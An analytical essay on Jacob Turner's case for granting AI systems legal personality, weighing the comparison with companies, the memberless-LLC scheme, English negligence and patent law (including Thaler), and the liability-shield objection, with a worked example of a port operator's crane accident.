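# Jacob Turner on legal personality for AI systems

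## What Turner means by legal personality, and the comparison with companies

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties in one's own name. A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. American writers often call this capacity "personhood". Human beings have it as natural persons, and companies, universities and states have it as artificial legal persons. Since the 1980s a few lawyers have asked whether an AI system could have it too. The English barrister Jacob Turner devoted a chapter of his book *Robot Rules* (published in 2018, with a 2019 copyright date) to the question. He compares AI systems with companies rather than with human beings. He treats legal personality as a tool that a society may extend to AI systems if that proves useful.

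Turner practises at Fountain Court Chambers in London. His cases range from airlines and sanctions to AI, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner*, and he represented Stephen Thaler in the UK Supreme Court. Thaler sought a patent for an invention that he said an AI system had devised, so he had no human inventor to name. Turner's book grew out of a ten-minute speech. In 2016 he was judicial assistant to Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, and helped him prepare a lecture on how to regulate AI.

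In *Why we need robot rules*, an article for the website Legal Futures, Turner divides the subject into three questions. Responsibility is about who is liable when AI causes harm. Rights is about whether there are grounds for giving AI the kind of personality that companies have. Ethics is about how AI should make choices, and whether there are some decisions it should not make. Turner lists personality under rights, but then also introduces it as one solution to the problem of responsibility. He has two different reasons for it in mind, which need separate treatment.

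### A bundle of rights, and a fiction

Turner defines legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, and says that giving it to an AI system does not mean treating the system as a human. He also calls it a fiction, which to lawyers means that the law treats something as a person for certain purposes, with real consequences, and not that it is a falsehood. Turner quotes Lord Sumption, who said in a 2013 Supreme Court case that a company's separate personality is in a sense a fiction, but that the whole of English company and insolvency law rests on it.

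The American philosopher John Dewey put the point more bluntly in a 1926 article that Turner also cites. Eric Orts, a professor at the Wharton School, revisits it in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons*. Dewey suggested that "person" in law could simply mean a unit that bears rights and duties. The word's meaning in psychology or morals would then be irrelevant, just as what "dry" means for a solid is irrelevant to a dry wine.

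On this definition, legal personality neither requires consciousness nor follows from it. A company is a legal person although it feels nothing, while a dog is not one although it presumably feels a good deal. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, describes how the leading American restatement of agency law (the law on acting for someone else) classes animals as instruments that people use. The restatement puts computer programs in the same class, with the qualification "at present". Moral rights are also distinct from legal personality, since they are claims that a being would have whether or not any law recognised them, and Turner discusses them in a separate chapter. Citizenship is a tie to a particular state, and Turner notes that states usually reserve nationality for humans.

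Saudi Arabia confused the issue in October 2017 by announcing that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. A declaration of citizenship does not establish whether Sophia can open a bank account, sign a lease or be sued for damages, which are questions of legal personality. Lawmakers could settle those questions for a machine without it looking human or having a nationality.

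Turner offers two possible justifications for granting AI systems legal personality. One is pragmatic: it can be hard to say who is responsible for what an AI system does (the accountability gap), and a separate legal person might be an elegant solution. The other is that personality could support the moral rights of AI systems, if they have any. He joins the two with "and/or", so either can stand without the other. The pragmatic justification requires no view about machine minds, so someone who is certain that no program will ever feel anything can accept it, just as she accepts that a company can owe her money. Proof that AI systems suffer would also not show that they ought to own property, since a welfare law like those that protect animals might do more for them.

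One can accept Turner's definition of legal personality without supporting legal personality for AI. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) distinguishes, much as Turner does, between instrumental reasons for granting it, such as accountability, and inherent ones, such as moral worth, and concludes that neither kind is yet enough for AI.

### How a company is a separate person

Turner cites *Salomon v Salomon & Co Ltd*, the leading English authority on the separateness of companies. The House of Lords decided it in November 1896, though lawyers date it 1897, after the volume of law reports it appears in. Aron Salomon was a London bootmaker who sold his business to a company he had just set up. The law required seven shareholders, so his wife and five of his children took one share each and he took 20,001. As part of the price, the company also gave him £10,000 of debentures, a secured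 debt to be repaid before ordinary creditors. The business soon failed, with nothing left for those creditors. The liquidator argued that the company was only Salomon under another name and that he should pay its debts, and the lower courts agreed. The House of Lords held that the company, once properly registered, was a different person from the man who controlled it, and that the debts were the company's alone.

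Salomon escaped because the law gave him two things. Separate personality meant that the company was the debtor. Limited liability, the rule that a company's owners lose at most what they put in, meant that nobody could make him top up its funds. A legislature can grant separate personality without limited liability, and Turner's comparison strictly needs only the separate personality. (The combination also invites abuse, which is the source of the main objection to extending it to AI.)

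The bundle differs from one kind of person to another. A company can merge with another but cannot marry. American corporations may spend money on political speech, under *Citizens United* (2010), but have no privilege against self-incrimination, under *Hale v Henkel* (1906). In Indian law a Hindu temple can sue, and in 1991 the English Court of Appeal let a ruined temple from Tamil Nadu reclaim a bronze idol that had turned up in London. An Indian High Court gave the Ganges and Yamuna rivers the rights of human beings in March 2017, but the country's Supreme Court blocked the ruling that July. Turner reads the defeat narrowly. In his view the rivers lack human rights but might still hold non-human ones. The bundle he sketches for AI in the Legal Futures article is similarly modest, and consists of holding property, suing and being sued.

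### Where the comparison strains

A company can act only through people, such as the directors and employees who sign its contracts and drive its vans. An AI system may act without a human deciding each step, and people draw opposite conclusions from this difference. Lord Neuberger, President of the UK Supreme Court from 2012 to 2017, wrote the foreword to Turner's book and thinks the difference favours personality for AI. The law already treats companies as persons even though they cannot act on their own initiative, so he sees a "real logical attraction" in doing the same for something that can. He admits that the humans behind a company make its personality less threatening to our ideas of normality.

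Orts sees the same difference as a reason against granting AI legal personality. He argues that companies consist at least partly of living people, whereas AI consists of processed residue from what people said and made in the past, and that cognitive power alone does not justify granting it personality. He would rather impose strict liability (liability without proof of fault) on the producers and users of AI, as the common law does on the keepers of dangerous animals.

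Neuberger's argument helps with attribution, since it makes some sense to hold the system responsible for an act that no human chose. But the argument does little for deterrence. A fine changes how a company behaves because people inside it worry about their money and their jobs, whereas an AI system on its own may not worry about anything. Perhaps developers can build systems that respond to threats to their own assets, but the history of companies offers no evidence on whether they can.

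Giving an AI system legal personality also requires defining what the person is. A company has a name and an entry in a register. AI systems can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs*, and what looks like a single agent is often a collection of instances running on several models. Turner anticipated some of this by listing verifiable identification or registration among the features of a workable regime, but a register entry would still have to specify which copies it covered.

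Turner also relies on the age of the company, writing in the Legal Futures article that limited liability companies with their own personality have existed "for thousands of years". For limited liability companies, that is badly wrong. Corporate bodies are old. Roman law let towns and some associations hold property apart from their members, and by 1612 English judges were working out the nature of corporations in the *Case of Sutton's Hospital*, which concerned a charity. Trading businesses were different. The American lawyer Matthew Scherer writes in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* (2016) that in late antiquity and the Middle Ages a company generally had no legal existence apart from its owners, who answered for its debts with everything they had. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* credits the Dutch with the model that other legal systems copied, and the Dutch East India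 Company dates from 1602. In England, people could form companies by simple registration only from 1844, and general limited liability followed in 1855.

The mistake does not undermine the comparison, which depends on lawmakers' power to create legal persons, not on how long they have used it. If anything, the real history supports Turner's comparison better. Legislators created the modern company fairly recently, because large industrial ventures needed capital and the old rules deterred investors.

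### Putting an AI system inside a company

Some lawyers think that an AI system could have most of the benefits of personality already, with no new law at all. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that this is possible in much of the United States. His vehicle is the American limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are its "members" and whose internal rules sit in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

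1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any hardware and intellectual property that the system depends on.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves an LLC with no members.

The argument depends on the last step, because an LLC without members would ordinarily dissolve. Bayern (2019) argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that it need not. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days with no members. He says this is only a default rule, which an operating agreement can change or remove. New York's statute allows 180 days or whatever other period the operating agreement provides. With such an agreement, the software would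 be running a company that can buy a house or file a lawsuit. The software could be as simple as a program that brokers cloud storage, as long as it had some arrangement for hiring a lawyer when someone sued it.

Bayern proposes two alternatives in case a court requires an LLC to have members. The founder can set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder can appoint 1,000 scattered strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to vote no.

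Scherer thinks judges would reject this. His main argument, which Bayern quotes from *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), is that an LLC "ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". New York law, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Scherer also argues more broadly that no legislature meant to give software control of companies and that courts would find the result absurd.

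Bayern replies that the New York definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute expressly provides for a company that has lost its last member. Virginia lets people form an LLC that has no members at the start. He adds that lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a dubious loophole too. His argument is the stronger one on whether an LLC can exist without members. But the LLCs formed without members are mostly shelf companies, intended for a later owner, and Bayern concedes that these differ from a company meant to run without people. A judge who disliked the scheme could also say that a "period" without members must eventually end.

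His practical argument is harder to answer. Suppose a software-run LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when it is worth $390,000. It is unclear who could sue or what a court would do with the house. Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, suggests in *Algorithmic Entities* that human survival may depend on rejecting the technique's premises.

Even if the scheme works, the AI system does not become a legal person. The company is the person, and it owns the system that runs it. Powell calls this indirect personhood. For direct personhood, a court or legislature would have to recognise the AI system itself as the holder of rights and duties, and a legislature could write a new bundle of them instead of borrowing the one that LLCs have. Turner puts the two routes under separate headings in his chapter. The difference has practical consequences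 in Idaho, which in 2022 became the first state to deny personality to AI by statute, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, published by AI Frontiers, says that such bans do not address whether non-persons can run a company.

A seat on a company's board is different from legal personality. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had appointed to its board a program called VITAL, short for Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences. The appointment gave VITAL a say in the affairs of an existing legal person, but no property and no capacity to sue. In American law it could not have been a true directorship, since corporate managers must be natural persons, although *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* notes that other kinds of firm may have legal persons as managers. Formal appointment may matter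 less than how much directors rely on a system. Oxford Law Blogs (2016) warned that human directors could grow complacent about a useful system and leave it in charge in practice. The system could then use the company's powers while owing no legal duties of its own.

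## The case for it: liability, ownership and investment

Turner's pragmatic argument for giving AI systems legal personality has four steps:

1. AI systems make choices that their makers did not foresee.
2. When such a choice does harm or creates something valuable, existing law struggles to settle who must pay or who owns the result.
3. A legal person with assets of its own would give the victim a defendant and the creation an owner.
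4. Societies already create legal persons when these are useful, as they do with companies, and could create this one.

Turner illustrates the first step with AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves baffled observers and even its programmers, but hours later proved to be the winning one. He argues that the original programmer cannot always answer for such choices, because some AI systems can now develop others and because ordinary users increasingly shape a system's behaviour in a way closer to training a dog than to writing code. He also likens designers to parents, whose children eventually become responsible for themselves. The comparison is limited because an AI system, unlike a grown child, has no legal liability and no money to pay damages until a legislature arranges both.

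Few people would now dispute the first step. The argument mostly depends on the second, that existing law leaves an accountability gap.

### Negligence, product liability and insurance

In *Responsibility for AI*, the third chapter of his book, Turner finds that AI's independence and unpredictability cause difficulties for each of the main legal rules. Someone is liable in negligence if she owed the victim a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. A developer who took every reasonable precaution may therefore not be liable for a mistake that nobody could have predicted. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, has suggested judging the machine's conduct instead, against the standard of a "reasonable computer". Turner replies that this could not work until bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization had agreed on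 common standards.

Product liability makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of fault. It is unclear how far this covers information. Turner cites two decisions by the same American appeals court. In 1985 it held the publisher of an aircraft landing procedure strictly liable for errors in it, but in 1991 it refused to treat a guide to wild mushrooms the same way. He also criticises the rule that a product is not defective merely because a better one came out later. The rule comes from the 1985 European directive, which the UK implemented through the Consumer Protection Act 1987. He thinks it may have suited traditional industrial goods but fits badly with software, which everyone expects its makers to patch, and especially with programs that keep learning.

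Insurance spreads the cost of accidents, but insurers choose what to cover. Turner mentions in his notes that they often exclude terrorism from their main policies, that California forbids cover for wilful acts, and that many insurers abandoned the American health insurance markets set up under Obamacare. He is presumably concerned that insurers could also decline to cover an AI system whose behaviour they cannot predict.

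Turner gives the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 as an example of a partial solution. When a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the Act requires its insurer to compensate the victim. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer or a software supplier. Turner objects that the Act leaves open who that is, and that Parliament has just "kicked down the road" the difficult questions.

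The objection is fair, but it isn't enough to support his argument. The victim has been compensated, and insurers and manufacturers, who can afford engineers and lawyers, are left to argue about the cause. Parliament achieved this without creating a new legal person. However, the Act relies on cars having number plates and on their owners already having to insure them, and much AI software has no equivalent of either.

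### The 2026 Legal Statement

In the Legal Futures article, Turner wrote that there was "no legal framework" for deciding who is responsible when AI systems make choices. He has since helped to write a much more reassuring account of English law, the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it on 7 July 2026. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) names him as one of six authors. The Statement does not show what Turner himself thinks the law should be, because it was written jointly and, as Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, it describes existing law and proposes no reforms. It does not bind judges, although they have followed the taskforce's earlier work on cryptocurrency. The Law Commission, which does propose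 reforms, raised legal personality for AI in a 2025 discussion paper.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) unequivocally concludes that AI has no legal personality in English law and can neither owe duties nor incur liability, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Someone else therefore has to answer for the harm. Contracts will usually settle who is liable among the businesses that build and use AI. Elsewhere, most claimants will rely on negligence, and the UKJT sees "no conceptual reason" why it cannot apply, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

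A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the example of a radiologist, who owes patients a duty of care whether or not she uses AI to read their scans. The developer of the scan-reading tool may owe them one too, if it should have known that the tool probably made harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee or that others did not test enough.

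Some defendants cannot avoid liability by blaming an AI system. An NHS trust cannot delegate its duty to keep its patients safe, so it could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if it took all reasonable care. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer, much as a motor insurer does under the 2018 Act. The authors also think that judges can cope with the opacity of AI systems. If a defendant failed to keep records, for example, a judge can draw inferences in the claimant's favour. Where several parties' failures combined to cause one injury, it may be enough that each made a material contribution.

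All this narrows Turner's gap but does not close it. Whittaker reports that developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm that AI causes autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable, and unforeseeable behaviour is what worries Turner. But an unforeseen choice can still cause a foreseeable kind of harm, and English law generally requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in and was burned in an explosion that nobody could have predicted. The House of Lords still held the Post Office responsible, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, the maker of a delivery robot that injures a pedestrian could be liable even if it could not have foreseen the particular manoeuvre, as long as it could have foreseen that the robot might run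 into people.

Two weaknesses are harder to answer. Strict liability under the 1987 Act covers AI inside a physical product, such as a robot, but probably not pure software, and the Law Commission is reviewing this. A&O Shearman also report that the authors concede courts may struggle to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable unless the law of negligence and other civil wrongs develops further. Yet Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the authors think a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. These positions are compatible, because greater autonomy may move responsibility from the user to the developer until even the developer could not have foreseen the harm.

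### Filling the accountability gap

Turner's chapter names four pragmatic benefits of legal personality, the first of which is filling a gap in liability. Someone injured by an AI system may face a data provider, a model developer, an application developer, a hosting company and a user, each blaming the others. If the system were a legal person, the injured person could sue it alone and recover damages from its assets.

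Even if an AI system were a legal person, someone harmed by it would still need a rule that made it liable. Either judges would compare its conduct with some standard, such as Abbott's reasonable computer, or the legislature would make it liable regardless of fault. The system would also need money to pay damages, and if its backers put in too little, the injured person might recover nothing. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, calls accountability gaps "often overstated". He considers an AI person that has duties but no property, with a central fund to pay its damages, and observes that this arrangement, in which personality would be a formality, would be closer to compulsory insurance.

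Simpler rules can also provide a defendant. Strict liability makes an existing company, such as the developer or operator, pay for the harm. Compulsory insurance ensures that money is available to pay the claim. A compensation fund can pay victims even when no one can tell which system caused the harm. Legal personality would not help in that case, because the victim would not know which AI person to sue.

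Turner considers New Zealand's accident scheme, which compensates injured people regardless of who was to blame. He also cites a German scheme for workplace accidents, which employers fund. In return, neither they nor the victim's colleagues can be sued unless they acted wilfully. People might take less care if they cannot be sued. Turner cites Donald Harris, an advocate of replacing personal injury claims with such schemes, who admits that the evidence on whether damages deter anyone is inconclusive.

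Legal personality for AI would allow a form of vicarious liability that English law currently lacks. An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs without having done anything wrong itself, but the employee must be a person capable of committing them. Mishcon de Reya report that the Legal Statement concludes nobody can be vicariously liable for what AI does, because AI is not a person. If AI systems became legal persons, a company might be liable for them as it is for its staff, and victims could reach the company's money as well as the system's. A legislature could get the same result in one sentence, though, by making whoever deploys an AI system liable as if the system were an employee.

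### Encouraging innovation

The second benefit is innovation and economic growth. Turner's citations around this point include *Salomon* and a history of corporate law, which suggests an argument from limited liability. Investors put money into risky companies partly because they know the most they can lose. If claims for an AI system's mistakes stopped at the system's own assets, developers would also know the most they could lose, and might build things they would otherwise consider too risky.

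Most developers already have this protection because they are companies, and a large company can isolate a risky project in a subsidiary. Personality for the AI system would add protection only by shielding the developing company itself from claims, which lawmakers can also do directly. Nuclear power is a precedent. In many countries the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for accidents up to a fixed limit and must carry insurance or other security to that amount, so victims know whom to sue and investors know roughly what an accident could cost them.

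Some firms may not want the protection. In his notes, Turner refers to a 2015 announcement by Volvo's chief executive that the company would accept all liability for its cars in autonomous mode. The announcement was good publicity, and a company less sure of its product might not have made the offer.

Turner also cites work on whether computers can make contracts. One could argue that AI agents would trade more easily if they could contract in their own names, but Chesterman doubts that they need to. Trading algorithms already make agreements with one another on behalf of existing persons, and he thinks courts can resolve the resulting disputes, such as those over mistakes, without new legal persons.

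Turner expects competition between countries to spread legal personality for AI. He predicts that if a small jurisdiction such as Singapore, Malta or the British Virgin Islands adopted it, others would follow to stay competitive. That may be a good forecast, but it is weak evidence that the change would be beneficial, because a country can attract businesses by making it harder for the people they harm to sue.

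The first two benefits are also difficult to have in full at once. An AI person would save its developer little if it had enough money or insurance to pay every claim, and any large saving would probably come from leaving some claims unpaid. But where existing law gives the victim of a harm nothing, even a modestly funded AI person would be an improvement for her.

### Distributing the fruits of AI creativity

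The third benefit concerns ownership. Turner points out that most legal systems do not settle what happens when AI creates something that would be protected by intellectual property rights if a human had made it. He mentions an AI-generated painting that Christie's sold in 2018 for over $430,000. Somebody plainly owned the canvas, but it is harder to say who, if anyone, owned the copyright and could stop other people from selling prints. If the AI system could own property, it could hold the copyright, and the income could go to its creditors or investors.

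Copyright law can assign ownership of computer-generated works without giving AI systems legal personality. In 1988 the UK made the author of such a work the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary" for creating it. Chesterman lists similar laws in New Zealand, India, Hong Kong and Ireland. These laws generally protect the works for a shorter time, and the deemed author has no right to be named. A Chinese court reached a comparable result in 2019, when it ordered a company to pay Tencent 1,500 yuan for copying a financial report that Tencent's software had written. The US Copyright Office refuses to register works that a machine produces without creative human input, which leaves them with no owner. That may be a reasonable choice if the purpose of copyright is to encourage people to create, since computers don't need that incentive.

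British patent law has no such provision, as Turner's client Stephen Thaler discovered. In October and November 2018 he applied for patents on two inventions, which Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Supreme Court rules that AI system cannot be named as inventor* describes as a food or drink container and a light beacon for attracting attention in an emergency. Thaler said that the inventor of both was DABUS, an AI machine he owned, and that owning it entitled him to the patents. The Comptroller-General of Patents rejected this in 2019, and Thaler lost in the High Court and then, by a majority, in the Court of Appeal.

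The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Thaler's last appeal on 20 December 2023, in *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023). The court held that an inventor must be a natural person under the Patents Act 1977, so DABUS could not be one. It also held that owning DABUS did not give Thaler a right to its inventions. The Act sets out completely who may obtain a patent, and anyone other than the inventor must claim through the inventor, which Thaler could not do because there was no human inventor.

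Thaler's lawyers had relied on accession, the doctrine that the owner of a thing also owns what it produces. Solicitors Journal's *Can patent protection be obtained for inventions generated by AI?* reports the comparison with a farmer who owns both the cow and the calf. Thaler also claimed the inventions as their first possessor, and warned that if nobody owned them, nobody could stop a stranger from wrongly obtaining the patents. These were arguments for a client, and Turner may not share them. Lord Kitchin, who gave the judgment, held that accession did not apply because an invention, unlike a calf, is not tangible property.

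The court left open whether the law ought to allow patents on inventions that AI makes by itself. Nobody tested whether DABUS had really done so, because the Comptroller accepted Thaler's claim that it had. Gowling WLG's *Patent applications must identify human inventors* quotes Lord Kitchin's remark that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had called himself the inventor and DABUS his tool. Many people who invent with AI can truthfully say this, but it becomes harder to say as the systems need less help, because the inventor must be the person who came up with the inventive concept.

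*Thaler* therefore reveals a gap in ownership, but legal personality alone would not have filled it. A company is a legal person but cannot be an inventor under the Patents Act 1977, because it is not a human being. DABUS would have failed for the same reason even if Parliament had made it a legal person. Parliament would also have had to amend the Act, and it could then have given the patent to the machine's owner, as Thaler wanted, without making DABUS a legal person.

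### Skin in the game

The last of the four benefits shares its name with a book by the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, which Turner cites. Taleb argues that people who take risks affecting others should bear some of the losses themselves. For AI, the idea is presumably that a system with its own assets would have something to lose.

Whether this would make an AI system more careful depends on its design. Chesterman notes that a fine would deter an AI system only if it were programmed to maximise economic gain. But designers who can make a system try to keep its money can probably also train it directly to avoid harm, which doesn't require it to have any money. A large enough award of damages would still shut down a system that paid for its own computing power, but a regulator could achieve the same by requiring the operator to post a deposit and ordering the system shut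 down once the deposit ran out.

Strict liability seems better suited to this purpose, because it puts the loss on people who already care about money and can retrain or withdraw the system. Investors in an AI person would also have a stake, but they could lose only what they had invested, so they would have less reason to be careful than a company liable for the full loss.

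## The liability-shield objection and the safeguards against it

If an AI with little money were a legal person with limited liability, people could use it to take risks at others' expense. Turner's main opponents on this point are Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. Their 2017 article *Of, for, and by the People*, which Turner cites several times in his notes, argues that purely synthetic entities should never become legal persons.

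The three agree with Turner that legal personality is a fiction and a divisible bundle of rights and duties, and they accept that a legislature could extend it to robots. They object that an AI person could easily use its rights against humans, while humans would struggle to enforce its duties. They expect two kinds of abuse.

In the first, people use the AI person as a liability shield. A business with a legally risky plan builds a robot to carry it out, so that any claims are made against the robot instead of the business. In the second, no one supports the AI person, though it would need someone to represent it in court and money to pay damages. Its creators could put money in an account at the start, but that money could later be withdrawn. The law can imprison a human who cannot pay, or make her apologise, but neither would mean much for a robot.

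### The Tin Council

Their main precedent is the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that tried to control the world price of tin. It ran up large debts, the price collapsed, and the Council became insolvent. Its creditors sued the member states. The House of Lords rejected their claims in 1989 because the contracts were with the Council, which had the legal capacities of a corporation, and not with the member states. The creditors could find no rule of English or international law that made the members pay.

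Bryson and her co-authors contrast this with a claim that an arbitral tribunal decided in 1926. The Cayuga, a Native American people, were a legal person in New York but not in international law. The tribunal dealt with the individual members instead, which it could do because its founding treaty required it to apply principles of fairness. The House of Lords was under no such requirement. Bryson and her co-authors fear that the first courts to deal with AI persons would be in the same position, with an unfamiliar kind of person and no precedents for reaching the people behind it.

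This is a good argument against creating AI persons carelessly, but a weaker one against creating them at all. The authors themselves say that lawmakers would have to address the problem. A statute could require the owners to pay whatever the AI person cannot, but the owners would then have no limited liability to encourage them to invest.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a port operator with £50 million uses an AI system to run its cranes. One night the system drops several containers on a neighbour's warehouse and causes £5 million of harm. If the system is a legal person, it has £2 million of its own and the operator owns it. The table is based on the assumptions that existing law would make the operator liable for the accident and that the other regimes would make the AI person liable instead.

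| Regime | AI person pays | Others pay | Neighbour goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operator liability | Nothing, as it is not a person | Operator: £5 million | Nothing |
| Personality with limited liability | £2 million | Nobody | £3 million |
| Personality with £3 million of compulsory insurance | £2 million | Insurer: £3 million | Nothing |
| Personality with minimum capital of £5 million | £5 million | Nobody | Nothing |

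Under limited liability, the neighbour bears the £3 million shortfall and recovers 40p in the pound. It would recover less if the AI person had other creditors. With insurance, the insurer pays the £3 million and recovers it over time through premiums, which the operator and its customers ultimately pay. Under a minimum capital requirement, the operator has to put in the extra £3 million before the cranes start work, and loses it in the accident.

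The regimes also give the operator different financial incentives to be careful. An operator liable for £5 million would save money by buying a £3 million safety system that was certain to prevent the accident. If it stood to lose only the £2 million in the AI person, an operator that cared only about money would not buy the system.

The two safeguards cover harm only up to an amount that lawmakers set in advance. If the containers had caused £20 million of harm, the operator could still have paid under ordinary liability, but either safeguard would have left the neighbour £15 million short.

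The liability-shield objection depends largely on the assumption that the AI person is liable *instead of* the operator. A statute could make it liable as well as the operator, and then the neighbour would collect £2 million from one and £3 million from the other. Personality shields the people behind the AI person only if the law also releases them from liability, or if they were never liable.

### Turner's reply, and *Prest v Petrodel*

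In *Animals have legal rights, so why not AI?*, an article for The Independent, Turner accepts that programmers could use AI persons cynically to evade responsibility. He replies that the same is true of companies, which nobody proposes to abolish. Instead, he writes, the law has developed principles that hold humans responsible "in exceptional cases".

He presumably means piercing the corporate veil, in which a court disregards a company's separate legal status to reach the people behind it. His chapter cites the leading English case, the UK Supreme Court's *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013).

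*Prest* was a divorce case in which the wife wanted the courts to transfer to her seven properties held by her husband's group of companies. The Court of Appeal held that it had no power to treat the companies' assets as available to her, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013). The Supreme Court unanimously ruled in her favour without piercing the corporate veil. It held that the companies were the legal owners but had the properties on resulting trust for the husband, who was entitled to their benefit. A court could therefore transfer them to his wife.

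Lord Sumption, who gave the lead judgment, separated two principles that earlier cases had mixed up. IndiaCorpLaw's *Petrodel v Prest* (2013) explains them. Under the concealment principle, a court may find out who is really acting behind a company when that matters legally, which leaves the veil intact. Under the evasion principle, it may disregard the company's separateness, but only when someone already has a legal obligation and deliberately uses a company to defeat it. One of Lord Sumption's examples was *Gilford Motor Co v Horne* (1933), in which a former managing director had promised not to take his old employer's customers, then set up a company to take them. New Law Journal reports that Lord Sumption did not think the husband in *Prest* had evaded any obligation in this way.

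The port operator would probably be safe under this test. The accident had not happened when it set up the AI person, so it had no existing liability to evade. The Court of Appeal had already held in *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990) that a group of companies may arrange its affairs so that future liabilities fall on one member and not another. *Prest* also concerned the opposite problem, since the wife wanted a company's property to satisfy a claim against its owner, whereas the neighbour wants the owner's money to satisfy a claim against the AI person. A practitioner writing in Solicitors Journal soon after the judgment advised that attempts to pierce the veil fail "in almost all cases".

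Turner's phrase "in exceptional cases" is therefore accurate, but a remedy that is rarely available is a poor answer to an objection about ordinary accidents. He could have relied instead on the principle that people behind a company are liable for their own carelessness. A claimant who can prove that carelessness does not need to pierce the corporate veil. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), a man who had developed asbestosis while working for a subsidiary recovered damages from its parent company because the parent itself had owed him a duty of care. Similarly, the neighbour could sue the port operator for failing to test the cranes properly, unless the statute that created AI persons removed that claim.

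The comparison with companies also helps Turner because the port operator can already put its cranes in a subsidiary with £2 million, so personality for AI adds less danger than its critics suggest. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor doubt that the reasons for tolerating the liability shield in companies apply to AI. They find it harder to identify a shared purpose or joint activity behind an AI system than behind a company, whose legal personality helps people invest and do business together.

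### Registering an AI person

Turner says a workable regime would allow an AI system to hold rights, obligations and assets, and would include verifiable identification or registration. Victims could then use the registration to identify whom to sue, and claim compensation from the system's assets. He also cites Basel III, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, which suggests that he had a minimum capital requirement in mind. Bank regulators can base such requirements on long records of how often borrowers default, but a regulator setting one for a new AI system would have much less evidence.

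Registration also requires a way to tell one AI system from another. In his notes, Turner refers to philosophers' debates about personal identity and to the film *Her*, in which what seems to be one AI character turns out to be many. He also mentions Google's personalised search, presumably because it is unclear whether people who get different results are using one system or several.

Copying causes the most trouble for the safeguards. Suppose the operator copies its crane system to ten other ports. If all eleven copies are one person, the same £2 million has to cover accidents at eleven ports. If each copy is a separate person, each needs its own capital, and a victim at one port cannot claim the capital of the other ten. An operator looking for a shield would prefer separate persons, so the law could not leave the choice to the operator.

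Model updates are easier to deal with. A company still owes its debts after all its staff have changed, and an AI person could likewise still owe its debts after engineers replace its model. Otherwise an operator could escape a claim by installing a new version.

A system may also be spread over many machines. The crane system might combine one company's language model with another's weather forecasts and run on rented servers in two countries. Novelli and colleagues point out that such a system may have no clear point of control, and it would be hard to say which parts belonged to the registered person.

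Curtis Karnow, an American lawyer, proposed a registry for AI agents in 1996 that would work much like insurance. A developer would submit an agent for testing and pay a premium based on its risks. The registry would then certify the agent by inserting a "unique encrypted warranty", which others could check before dealing with it. The registry would also compensate people for harm involving certified agents. Tom Allen and Robin Widdison proposed a similar registry in the same year, which would also state what each agent was competent to do and the limits on its liability.

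Such an entry would help a shipping company decide whether to trust the crane system with a £5 million cargo. The company could see that the AI person's liability stopped at £2 million, and buy insurance or go elsewhere. The warehouse owner had no such choice, because it never agreed to deal with the system. Encryption can show that an agent is the one the registry certified, but anyone who copies the whole agent may copy the certificate with it, and an agent that keeps learning may soon behave differently from the one that passed the tests. So the registry would have to track running copies and retest them from time to time.

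Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by making the register entry the person and treating the software as something that acts for it. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) say in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that when the law gives a river personality, the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, not the river itself. An AI person could similarly consist of a name, a bank account and a list of the programs whose acts count as its own. Such a person would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary company that uses AI.

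### Who would qualify, and who would own it

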